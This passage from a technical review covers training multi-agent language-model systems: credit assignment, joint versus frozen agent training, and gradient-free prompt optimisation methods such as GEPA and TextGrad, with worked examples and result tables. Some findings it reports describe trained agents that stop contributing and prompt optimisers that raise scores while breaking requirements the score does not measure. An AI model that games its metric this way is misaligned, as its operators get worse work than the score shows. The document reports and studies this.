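| Language-model judge | Unknown | Unknown | Reading each trace, or writing a function once | No, except to check the judge |
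| Market | Depends on the accuracy of the bids | Unknown for language models | Bids at every sale | No |

When rerunning the system takes little compute and the trace is complete, reruns give the most reliable estimates of each agent's contribution. Engineers can also use them to check whether a critic or judge that needs less compute is good enough. When an agent's actions have lasting effects outside the trace, engineers have to rely on prediction or judgement, or accept the noise in the shared reward.

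Most of the evidence comes from small teams and short tasks. The StarCraft teams had three to nine units. C3 trained two or three agents on mathematics problems, and CCPO trained two. Of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, C3 is the only one that explicitly estimates the counterfactual value of single messages. Moonshot reports 300 agents for Kimi K2.6. One comparison per agent, with four alternatives and four continuations of each, would take 4,800 partial reruns of a single task.

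## Should the agents be trained together or one at a time?

The credit a planner gets for a message depends on the solver that reads it. Suppose the solver learns, and its success rate after message B rises from 50% to 95% while its rate after message A stays at 90%. The planner's gradient changes from 0.4 to −0.05, so message A, which it was learning to send, is now the worse one. Each agent's task changes while the others learn, which researchers call non-stationarity. An engineer can train all the agents at once, keep some fixed while others learn, or let them take turns.

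Non-stationarity arises even when gradients are available. In the two-layer network, the derivative for *w*₁ was −4 × 3 × 2, where the 3 is the current value of *w*₂, so training the second layer changes the first layer's derivative too. Backpropagation handles this by recomputing every derivative after each small step. Doing the same for a team of agents requires new rollouts, which take a lot of compute, so training often reuses old ones or takes larger steps.

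Large simultaneous steps can cancel each other out. In the earlier example, the two agents' program works only if both use metres or both use feet. Suppose the first uses metres with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so they succeed 18% of the time. If the first agent alone drops to 0.1, or the second alone rises to 0.9, success rises to 82%. If both make their change at once, they swap units and success stays at 18%. If each moves by only 0.08 in the same direction, success rises to 30%. By the coagent theorem, small steps like these improve performance when every agent's gradient is computed for the same version of the team.

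### A worse convention that no gradient escapes

Even with small steps, agents can get stuck with a poor convention, like the clumsy notation for hints. A small game shows when this happens. Suppose two agents earn 2 if both use a new convention for their messages, 1 if both keep the old one and 0 otherwise. If the first uses the new convention with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the expected reward is

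*J* = 2*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *p* − *q* + 3*pq*,

and the first agent's exact gradient is

∂*J*/∂*p* = 3*q* − 1.

The new convention gives the first agent a higher expected reward only if *q* is above 1/3. If both agents start at 0.2, each has a gradient of −0.4, so both move towards the old convention and end with a reward of 1. Neither backpropagation nor better credit assignment would help, because the gradient is already exact.

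Training one agent at a time doesn't remove the trap, and it makes the outcome depend on which agent trains first. From a different start, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, the first agent's gradient is 0.5. If it trains to completion while the second stays fixed, it adopts the new convention, the second then follows, and they earn 2. The second agent's gradient is −0.4, so if it trains first, both end up with the old convention. Training both at once, in small steps on the two probabilities, reaches the new convention from this start. A better starting point does help reliably, and one way to get it is to show both agents examples of the new convention before reinforcement learning begins.

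### The hardness of decentralised control

Finding the best possible team is far harder than finding a nearby improvement. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues considered agents that share a reward but each see only part of the situation. They proved that deciding whether any set of policies reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents, so no algorithm can answer every case in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm does exist for a single agent that sees everything.

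The number of possible policies gives a sense of the difficulty. An agent that makes one of two observations at each step can have 1,023 different histories by its tenth decision. With two possible actions, it therefore has 2^1023 deterministic policies, and the value of each depends on how the other agent responds to observations the first never sees.

The theorem is not a reason to prefer joint training over separate training, because it already assumes a central planner that knows exactly how the environment works and computes all the policies in advance. Derivatives would not remove the difficulty. The theorem describes the worst case, so a team may still improve on ordinary tasks. If the agents could freely share everything they observed, their problem would reduce to that of a single agent with partial information, which is still hard but less so. Research subagents that work in separate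 contexts and return short reports share only part of what they observe.

### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot says it avoided joint training for its model Kimi K2.5 because joint training makes credit ambiguous and training unstable. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work and creates subagents. The subagents stay frozen, and their runs do not enter the training objective. The Prompting Guide, an educational website, adds that the subagents run on fixed checkpoints (saved earlier versions of the model) and that the orchestrator treats their work as observations of its environment.

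An orchestrator trained with frozen subagents adapts to their weaknesses. In the running example, freezing the solver would keep the planner's gap at 0.4 throughout training, but it would also keep the solver's success rate after B at 50%, even if the solver could easily have learned to do better. In the convention game, the old convention is the best choice if the partner stays fixed at 0.2.

An orchestrator can adapt by doing all the work itself, even when it could run subagents in parallel. Moonshot's Kimi site describes this as a common failure, called serial collapse. To prevent it, Moonshot adds a reward for parallel work early in training. The resulting system directs up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps. Zhang considers it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, since the public documents on Codex and Claude Code do not disclose whether their coordination is trained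 with reinforcement learning.

An outside test suggests that Kimi K2.5 learned to run many subagents but not always to save time by doing so. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer the tasks themselves, and they chose their subagents from a common pool of models. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi's average score was 32.8, against 50.5 for GPT-5.4 and about 40 for three other large open models. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of freezing, because the models differ in much more than their orchestration training and the subagents were not the ones Kimi trained with.

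The reverse arrangement trains a subagent and freezes the main agent. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes s3, a search agent that gathers documents for a frozen model. Its reward is

accuracy with s3's documents − accuracy with the documents from a basic search.

This is a difference reward with the basic search as its default. The frozen model can be a closed one such as Claude. The survey reports that training the searcher this way can take far less data than training the model that uses it.

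### Why joint training can become unstable

In joint training with GRPO, all agents normally share one mean reward *μ* and one standard deviation *σ* per task. But agents do not all act in every rollout. An agent that the system uses mainly on difficult runs sees a different distribution of rewards, with its own mean *μ*ₖ and standard deviation *σ*ₖ. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that the mean squared size of such an agent's gradient estimate is

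E[‖*z*ₖ‖²] · (*σ*ₖ² + (*μ*ₖ − *μ*)²)/*σ*² + Δₖ,

where *z*ₖ is essentially the derivative of the log-probability of the agent's output. The term Δₖ comes from any correlation between the size of that derivative and the reward, and Feng and colleagues found it small in practice. The fraction in the middle is the problem.

Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed, and a search agent acts in only two, the failure and one success. For the group, *μ* = 0.875 and *σ*² = 0.109. For the search agent, *μ*ₖ = 0.5 and *σ*ₖ² = 0.25. The fraction is then (0.25 + 0.14)/0.109, or about 3.6, so the search agent's typical update is nearly twice as large as it would be if the fraction were 1. Almost all the excess comes from the failure, which has an advantage of −2.65.

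Dr. MAS normalises each agent's rewards using only the steps at which that agent acted:

*A*ₖ = (*R* − *μ*ₖ)/*σ*ₖ.

The fraction becomes exactly 1, and the search agent's two outputs get advantages of +1 and −1. The change can also assign blame more accurately. If the search agent acts in two rollouts and both fail, its outputs get no update because neither did better than the other. The agent that decided to search still learns from the comparison with rollouts without a search.

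The experiments used a solver and a verifier for mathematics, and a verifier, a search agent and an answering agent for questions that need web search. The agents either shared one set of weights or each had its own. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 16 attempts per question.

| Task and model | Single agent | Shared weights, GRPO | Shared weights, Dr. MAS | Own weights, GRPO | Own weights, Dr. MAS |
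|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Feng and colleagues report that Dr. MAS improves on ordinary GRPO by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, but these gains are relative and equal 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from one run in which ordinary GRPO collapsed to 28.0% because the team learned never to call the search agent. In the other three search settings, the gain was between 1.0 and 2.4 points. In the setting that collapsed, using each agent's own standard deviation with the group's mean raised accuracy to 42.9%, and using each agent's own mean with the group's standard deviation raised it to 39.1%. Badly scaled updates therefore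 seem to have caused most of the drop in accuracy. Dr. MAS does not separate each agent's contribution to a result, which Feng and colleagues list as a remaining source of instability.

### Agents that stop contributing

When a team stops calling its search agent, it is working with one fewer agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same tendency in ReMA, where one agent plans and monitors the work and another carries out the reasoning. Both agents use the same weights with different prompts. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of its messages and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed.

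Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly, then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. The reasoning agent often sent blank messages or copied what the planner had written. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Prompting the agents to avoid trivial replies raised the trained team's accuracy to 75.6%.

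The convention game shows how such a state can sustain itself. Careful reasoning helps only if the planner uses it, and the planner benefits from using it only if the reasoning is careful. Once either agent stops, the other has little reason to continue.

Zhang and colleagues blame the way ReMA's training averages over turns, which divides each rollout's contribution by its number of turns so that long rollouts do not dominate. Suppose two successful rollouts begin identically and have the same advantage, but one ends after two turns and the other after six. Each turn is weighted 1/2 in the short rollout and 1/6 in the long one, so the choice that led to the short rollout is reinforced three times as strongly. Blank replies tend to shorten rollouts, at least early in training.

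This explanation is incomplete because the same weights also discourage a short rollout three times as strongly when it fails. Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives the short rollout the larger gradient whether it succeeds or fails, although they write that training penalises short failures less. The averaging therefore favours short rollouts among successes and long ones among failures, and its net effect depends on the mix of successes and failures. Their experiments do support removing the averaging. Restoring it to their improved method lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks tested, from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench and by smaller or noisier amounts on the others.

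The improved method, Dr. MAMR, also rewards a message for its influence on the next one. It compares the probability of the next message with and without the earlier one, and averages the result over similar messages in other rollouts. A confident mistake can also have a large influence, so this signal works only alongside the reward for a correct answer. A further reward teaches the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that work is misleading it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. Two agents trained with ReMA averaged 52.0%, which was worse than the 55.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO.

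### Joint training compared with independent training

The memory system in *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* allows a more direct comparison. An extraction agent picks facts out of a long conversation history, a profile agent summarises the user's preferences, and a retrieval agent finds relevant memories and answers questions. Each has a reward of its own. The extraction agent's, for example, is

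0.8 × (relevant facts kept / all relevant facts) + 0.2 × (relevant facts kept / all facts that are kept or relevant).

The method, CoMAM, adds a share of the final-answer reward to each agent's own reward. For each agent, it ranks a task's rollouts once by the agent's own reward and once by the final-answer reward, and it gives a larger share to agents whose two rankings agree more. This measures correlation, not how the final answer would have changed if the agent had acted differently. The shares also stay close to equal. For example, agreement scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give shares of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

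The table shows accuracy in percent for three history lengths, measured in tokens. The agents have separate weights, and each figure is the average of at least three runs.

| Training | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| One agent at a time, others fixed | 57 | 61 | 59 |
| Joint, reward for the final answer only | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Joint, each agent's own reward only | 57 | 65 | 61 |
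| Joint, both rewards, equal shares | 62 | 65 | 63 |
| Joint, both rewards, CoMAM's shares | 64 | 70 | 66 |

CoMAM beat independent training by 7 to 9 points. Joint training with only the final reward beat independent training by only 1 to 3 points, so most of the improvement came from giving each agent more specific feedback. When one of the three agents was frozen without training while the other two learned, accuracy was 2 to 12 points lower than with the full method.

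Joint training also saved time. With the 128,000-token histories, training the agents one after another took 790 steps in total, while joint training took 350. A step takes about as long either way, because even a frozen agent has to run for the system to produce an answer. The agents' roles have clear measures of success, but a planner that writes hints may not.

### Taking turns

Independent training finishes one agent before starting the next. A finer alternation gives each agent a small update in turn, taking the earlier updates into account. *SAT* (sequential agent tuning; Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. In the example with metres and feet, the first agent would switch units, and the second would then keep its own because they already match.

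For each round of updates, Xie and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement:

*J*_new − *J*_old ≥ Σ *L*ᵢ − (2*γ*/(1 − *γ*)²) *A*_max Σ √(*δ*ᵢ/2) − (1/(1 − *γ*)) Σ *ζ*ᵢ.

Here *L*ᵢ is the estimated gain from agent *i*'s update, *δ*ᵢ limits how far its policy may move in any situation, *A*_max is the largest possible advantage and *ζ*ᵢ is the error in the estimated advantages. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The result holds for any order of updates, provided that:

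- every agent stays within its limit in every situation,
- the advantages describe the team as it stands after the earlier agents' updates, and
- the gains exceed the penalties, including a further one for the limited number of rollouts.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. By Xie and colleagues' upper limit, an update within *δ* can gain at most √(2*δ*) *A*_max/(1 − *γ*). The first penalty is *γ*/(1 − *γ*) times that maximum, or nine times when *γ* = 0.9, so the formula cannot guarantee an improvement at any *γ* of 0.5 or above. Smaller steps don't help, because the maximum gain and the penalty shrink at the same rate. In the older theory for single agents, the penalty is proportional to *δ* instead of its square root, so small enough steps do guarantee an improvement.

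The practical algorithm also relaxes the conditions. It collects rollouts once per round and reweights them to approximate rollouts from the partly updated team. It truncates large weights, which introduces some bias. It also checks only that a high percentage of situations stay within the limit.

The main results are hard to interpret. The paper's text reports that a team of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models scored 70.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but its main table lists that score for a team of Llama models and 86.3% for the Qwen3 team. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 81.4%, so the small team beat it only if the higher figure is right. A later table is consistent with the lower figure. The main comparisons are with single models and with teams that debate or play roles, so they do not separate the effect of taking turns from the effects of other differences in training.

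Xie and colleagues replaced two of the three models in the trained Qwen3 team with 8-billion-parameter versions and continued training. The average over three benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 66.9, about the same as the 66.5 for a team of the same models trained from scratch. A larger model did not always help, since replacing one agent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the average to 55.9.

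### Filtering the credit that subagents receive

A shared reward also goes to subagents that misled the team. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *From Delegation to Coordination* with LEAD-RL, a method for research systems. A main agent sends assignments to as many as 16 subagents per rollout, and each subagent searches the web in its own context and returns a report. All of the agents use the same weights. If the subagents were frozen during training and the updated model then took over both roles, the main agent would be working with different subagents from those it trained with.

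During training, a separate language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. It receives the question, the correct answer, the assignment, the report and the evidence the subagent found, but not the team's final answer. A report can be helpful without containing the answer, for instance if it rules out a plausible candidate. A correct guess without evidence is neutral, and a report is harmful only if it makes a materially misleading claim. If DeepSeek's confidence is below 0.8, the label becomes neutral.

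The label *c* then acts as a gate on the team's GRPO advantage *A*:

- helpful: *g*(*c*, *A*) = max(*A*, 0)
- neutral: *g*(*c*, *A*) = *A*
- harmful: *g*(*c*, *A*) = min(*A*, 0)

A helpful report can never count against its author, and a harmful one can never count in its favour. The main agent receives *A* unchanged. Each subagent receives

*A*_sub = *w* · *g*(*c*, *A*)/max(1, *n*),

where *n* is the number of trainable subagents in the rollout whose gated advantage is not zero. The weight *w* starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2 during training. Dividing by *n* stops rollouts with many subagents from dominating the update.

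Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds, giving it an advantage of 1.73, and its three subagents wrote one helpful, one neutral and one harmful report. With *w* = 0.4, the subagents that wrote the helpful and neutral reports each receive 0.4 × 1.73/2 = 0.35, and the third receives nothing. In a failed rollout, where the advantage is −0.58, a subagent that wrote a helpful report would receive nothing, and the others would split the negative credit.

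Wu and colleagues describe the gate as a filter that leaves the correctness of the final answer as the only team reward, but in effect it also rewards reports for getting good labels. Suppose the reports have no influence on the result, the team succeeds half the time, and the advantages are +1 for success and −1 for failure. Before scaling, reports labelled helpful would still receive 0.5 on average, neutral ones 0 and harmful ones −0.5. The gate therefore changes the expected gradient, which a baseline does not, and whether the change helps or hurts depends on the judge.

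To isolate the effect, Wu and colleagues compared four versions of Ling-3-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. All three kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same model, already trained on supervised examples, and used the same data. The critical path is the number of tool calls made by the main agent plus those made by the slowest subagent in each parallel batch. If the main agent makes 10 calls and sends out three subagents that make 5, 8 and 20, the critical path is 30 calls. Running everything in sequence would take 43, so the speedup is 1.43.

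| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Critical path (steps) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 72.50 | 27.11 | 12.89 | 403.37 | 1.35 |
| Main agent only | 70.39 | 27.42 | 11.21 | 421.76 | 1.42 |
| Joint, shared credit | 71.00 | 21.15 | 13.84 | 323.30 | 1.39 |
| Joint, gated credit | 73.49 | 31.52 | 9.87 | 244.22 | 1.71 |

Training only the main agent and training all agents with shared credit both made the model less accurate than it was at the supervised start. Shared credit also made helpful reports rarer and harmful ones more common, as one would expect if subagents learn from results they did not cause. Only gated credit improved on the starting model. It also shortened the critical path by 39.5%, although training included no reward for speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduce repeated searching, but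 they did not measure this directly.

The differences in accuracy are small. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. The gated version's lead of 1.0 point over the supervised start could easily be chance, and its lead of 2.5 points over shared credit is suggestive at best. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the three runs lasted 35, 34 and 60 updates, in table order. The gated version has an advantage on the figures for helpful and harmful reports because it was trained on the kind of judgement that produced them. The shorter critical path does not depend on the judge's labels and is a much larger difference.

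Most of the model's improvement came before reinforcement learning. The original Ling-3-Flash scored 58.0% in the same system. The supervised stage added 14.5 points, and the gated training added 1.0. The full training also taught the model to benefit from delegation. Adding subagents changed the original model's accuracy from 59.0% to 58.0%, but raised the trained model's from 66.5% to 73.5%.

### When each regime has evidence behind it

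Freezing is the only option for closed subagents, and Moonshot has used it at a far larger scale than any of the joint-training studies. Freezing makes sense when the subagents are already capable and the main difficulty is deciding what to delegate. Where researchers could train the other agents too, freezing them lowered accuracy in CoMAM and did no better than the alternatives in LEAD-RL.

The case for joint training is strongest when each agent can get feedback on its own work. With only a shared reward, joint training beat independent training by 1 to 3 points in CoMAM, and it beat training the main agent alone by 0.6 points in LEAD-RL, a difference within sampling error. Normalising rewards separately for each agent takes almost no extra computation and prevented complete collapse in one case, so there is little reason to leave it out when agents act at different rates.

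There is a sound reason to update agents one at a time when the updates are large, but SAT's guarantee does not cover realistic settings, and its experiments do not compare this approach with updating the same team simultaneously. Updating one agent at a time is most attractive for replacing an agent in a team that already works.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning may matter more than any of these choices, because it can start both agents on the better side of a threshold. In the convention game, that threshold is 1/3, and every regime that starts on the better side of it leads to the better convention.

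## How can prompts, code and wiring be improved without gradients?

Customers can't train the weights of a closed model, but they can rewrite its prompts, edit the scripts around it and change which agents exchange messages. None of these changes has a useful derivative, so engineers can instead try many versions and keep the one that scores best, or ask a language model to read a failed run and propose a revision.

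Suppose three agents answer questions from a document collection. The retriever writes a search query and fetches documents, the solver answers from them, and the checker approves or rejects the answer. A user asks how many people live in the town where the painter Vera Holt was born. The retriever searches for "Vera Holt" and finds a biography that names the town but not its population. The solver guesses 12,000. The checker approves this because its prompt requires only that the answer be a number. The correct figure is 8,400, so the run scores 0.

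### Searching by score

DSPy, a programming library for systems of language models, can improve prompts by adding worked examples, called demonstrations. As Lee and colleagues describe it, DSPy runs the system to generate candidate demonstrations and uses the scores to decide which to keep. It would discard the failed Holt run. But if the retriever had happened to search for the town on a similar question and the team had succeeded, DSPy could add that query to the retriever's prompt as an example. This method doesn't require diagnosing the failure, but the system has to succeed at least occasionally.

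MIPRO searches over instructions as well as demonstrations. Ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations for each of the three agents give a million combinations, far too many to test. MIPRO therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and favours combinations with high predicted scores. The Holt run would slightly lower the predicted score of the current combination. Only comparisons across many runs could show which of the three prompts was at fault.

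### Written criticism in place of derivatives

TextGrad imitates backpropagation with text. An evaluator model compares the answer with the correct one and describes the error. A second model then works backwards through the system and writes suggestions for each agent, based on the messages and the criticism of later steps. An optimiser model uses these suggestions to revise each agent's prompt. After the Holt run, it might add instructions for the checker to require a source for every figure, for the solver not to guess, and for the retriever to run a second search about the town.

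Trace updates every prompt involved in a single model call, which takes as input an evaluator's comment on the result and the relevant part of the execution record. Because this input covers the whole chain, the model could detect that the biography named the town and make most of the correction in the retriever's prompt.

Lee and colleagues describe two weaknesses of TextGrad's approach that Trace addresses. First, the number of model calls grows with the number of agents. With *n* agents, TextGrad makes one evaluation, *n* critiques and *n* revisions, for a total of 2*n* + 1 calls, or 7 for three agents and 21 for ten. Trace needs two calls however many agents there are, though the record it reads gets longer as agents are added. Second, errors can build up along the chain of critiques. If each critique has a 90% chance of being sound when the one before it was, the last of three is sound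 73% of the time and the last of ten 35%.

Derivatives don't degrade in this way, and a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss. An instruction such as "Check your sources" can't be scaled down like a gradient step, so the revised prompt may be better or worse, and the only way to find out is to run it.

### Testing the analogy with gradients

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that textual feedback doesn't work like a gradient. The paper tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators, replacing the correct answers in the feedback with false ones. Gradient training on false answers would teach a model to give them, but here accuracy did not fall significantly in any of 12 comparisons. Training for 100 steps also didn't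 make the model overfit its training questions, although gradient descent on so few examples normally would.

They also asked a model to write the new prompt in one step, without the chain of critiques. The critiques did significantly better only on the logic puzzles, and only when each new prompt replaced the old one without a validation check. The settings with validation had only five runs each, too few to detect moderate differences. Each test optimised a single prompt, so these results do not cover long chains of agents.

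The feedback did help on the puzzles and the arithmetic, where prompts revised using the model's attempts beat prompts that a model had improved without seeing any. Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mainly produces general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short, and that a wrong answer key does little harm to such advice.

One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles included a false claim. A critic model had wrongly judged that one puzzle had a definite solution, and the revised prompt told the solver never to accept "unknown" too early because every puzzle had an answer. Some puzzles have none, but the instruction still raised accuracy because the solver usually answered "unknown" when it had stopped working on a solvable puzzle.

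### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written criticism with an evolutionary search. GEPA keeps a pool of versions of the system and repeats five steps:

1. It picks a version from the pool and one agent within it, taking the agents in turn.
2. It runs that version on a few training tasks.
3. A language model reads the agent's prompt, the traces, the scores and any textual feedback, such as compiler errors, and writes a new prompt.
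4. GEPA runs the revised version on the same tasks and discards it unless it scores higher.
5. It tests a successful revision on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA chooses a version to revise at random from those with the best score on at least one validation task, leaving out any version that another matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. Versions that lead on more tasks are more likely to be chosen. This keeps specialists in the pool even if their average score is low. On four tasks, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 percentage points, while always revising the version with the best average gained 6.1.

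In the Holt example, GEPA would change only one prompt at a time. If it changed the retriever's prompt, the new version might resemble one that GEPA wrote for the second search in a question-answering system. That prompt tells the model to look for linked information missing from the first documents, and gives a population question as an example.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trained the model's weights on 24,000 rollouts per task. The table shows scores in percent for Qwen3 8B. MIPROv2 is a later version of MIPRO.

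| Task | Unoptimised | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (delegating without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
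| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA beats GRPO by an average of 6 points. More than 90% of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where better search queries can make a large difference. GRPO scored higher only on AIME, by 6 points, or about two of the 30 problems.

The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts counts only those GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt. GEPA's full rollout budgets were 3 to 13 times smaller than GRPO's. Agrawal and colleagues also note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts with GRPO. The comparison therefore shows that GEPA learns faster from a few thousand rollouts, but not that it would still outperform GRPO if weight training continued for much longer.

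GEPA also beat the other text-based methods on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model. It gained 12.2 points on average, compared with 6.1 for TextGrad, 5.6 for MIPROv2 and 3.3 for Trace.

### Does the feedback cause the gains?

A search that tries enough prompts will find some good ones even if it never examines the failures. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tests a method in which a model repeatedly writes a prompt after seeing a few randomly chosen training examples, and the prompt with the best validation score is kept. On GPT-4.1 Mini and GEPA's six benchmarks, this method matched GEPA's average accuracy. It used an average of 1,761 rollouts per task, against GEPA's 3,936, and cost $7.70 instead of $11.34.

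GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, while the simple method made up the difference on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. On HoVer, the simple method's first, smaller search did poorly, and the reported result took 7,068 rollouts. The overall tie also comes from a single run. These results suggest that resampling can account for much of the gain when a clear task description is enough, and that reading failed attempts helps more when the agent has to work out what is missing.

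Chen also replicated GEPA. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 51.1% to 62.5%, a slightly larger gain than in the original paper. On HotpotQA, it raised the score from 40.3% to 63.3%, close to the original result.

*When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) gives evidence that feedback contributes to GEPA's gains. It tracked 2,218 candidates on five tasks and two models, and compared revisions based on failures with an optional step that merges prompts from two candidates. Revisions did better than merges in all ten combinations of task and model. The average effect of a revision on the validation score ranged from −0.5 to +4.5 points, so the total gain comes from building on a few successful revisions.

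*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, GEPA improved neither model, and for Qwen it kept the original one-line prompt. The HotpotQA result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because the models received the documents directly, so there was no search query to improve.

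Part of the DeepSeek gain came from learning the expected answer format, for instance to write exact values instead of decimals. Giummarra and colleagues also show how easily a search can mistake luck for progress. If *k* prompts are no better than the original and the search tests each on the same *n* tasks, the best will still appear to gain roughly

(*σ*/√*n*) √(2 ln *k*),

where *σ* is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the original's. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, *σ* was 0.181, *n* was 100 and *k* was 9, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt had gained only 1.3 points in validation, and it scored 0.8 points below the original on new questions.

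Capable models may benefit less from prompt optimisation. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no statistically significant improvement from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models, and one unguided search produced prompts whose accuracy fell as low as 13%.

Optimizing a prompt can also raise its score while introducing faults that the score doesn't measure. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on HotpotQA. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but far more answers lacked valid citations. The new prompts made the model reason before writing its answer in the required format, and a 200-token limit cut off 14% to 47% of responses before any answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens solved the problem. In a multi-agent system, a cut-off message could stop the next agent from working, so the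 score needs to include whether messages follow the required format.

### Smaller gains in larger teams

Most of these tests optimised one prompt or a short pipeline. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, adapted GEPA to teams by revising the agents' prompts one at a time, using the team's result and each agent's own traces. Across nine tasks, a single agent's score rose by 4.2 points on average, while the average change for four team arrangements ranged from −0.5 to +2.3 points. The score of one team that voted on mathematics problems fell from 76% to 60%.

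They also varied the team's size on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose on average by 2.4 points with two agents and 0.6 with four, but fell by 0.9 with eight and 2.1 with ten. These differences are small, and so are the test sets: LiveCodeBench scores, for example, move in steps of two points, so many of the changes amount to a single problem. The trend is still what one would expect if improvements to one agent get lost in later exchanges.

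Bai and Shi conclude that prompt optimisation is more effective when agents send structured messages, with fixed fields such as evidence and confidence. GEPA improved teams using structured messages by 4.3 points and teams using free text by 1.6. But the structured teams started lower, at 17.9% compared with 21.1%, and ended slightly lower, at 22.1% compared with 22.8%. The MIPRO results support the conclusion better, as the structured teams ended at 24.1% and the free-text teams at 21.3%.

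### Optimas: a local reward for each component

Testing every new prompt on the full team takes many runs. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains a local reward for each component being improved. This reward scores the component's output given its input, so an engineer can compare prompts for the retriever without running the solver and checker each time.

To collect training data, Optimas runs the system up to the component, samples two outputs, and continues the run from each. It labels the output with the better final result *y*⁺ and the other *y*⁻. In the Holt example, "Vera Holt birthplace population" would probably beat "Vera Holt". The local reward *r* then learns to rank such pairs by minimising

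−log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

where *x* is the component's input and *σ* is the logistic function. All the local rewards share one language model, Llama 3 8B, with a separate output layer for each component.

Optimas then picks a component at random and improves it with a method suited to its type. For a prompt, it generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest average local reward. For the weights of an open model, it trains with PPO. For numerical settings or the choice of model, it samples from the options, favouring those with high local rewards. It accepts the change only if the whole system scores better on 20 validation examples. After each accepted change, it collects new pairs and updates the local rewards, because a new solver may need different queries from the retriever.

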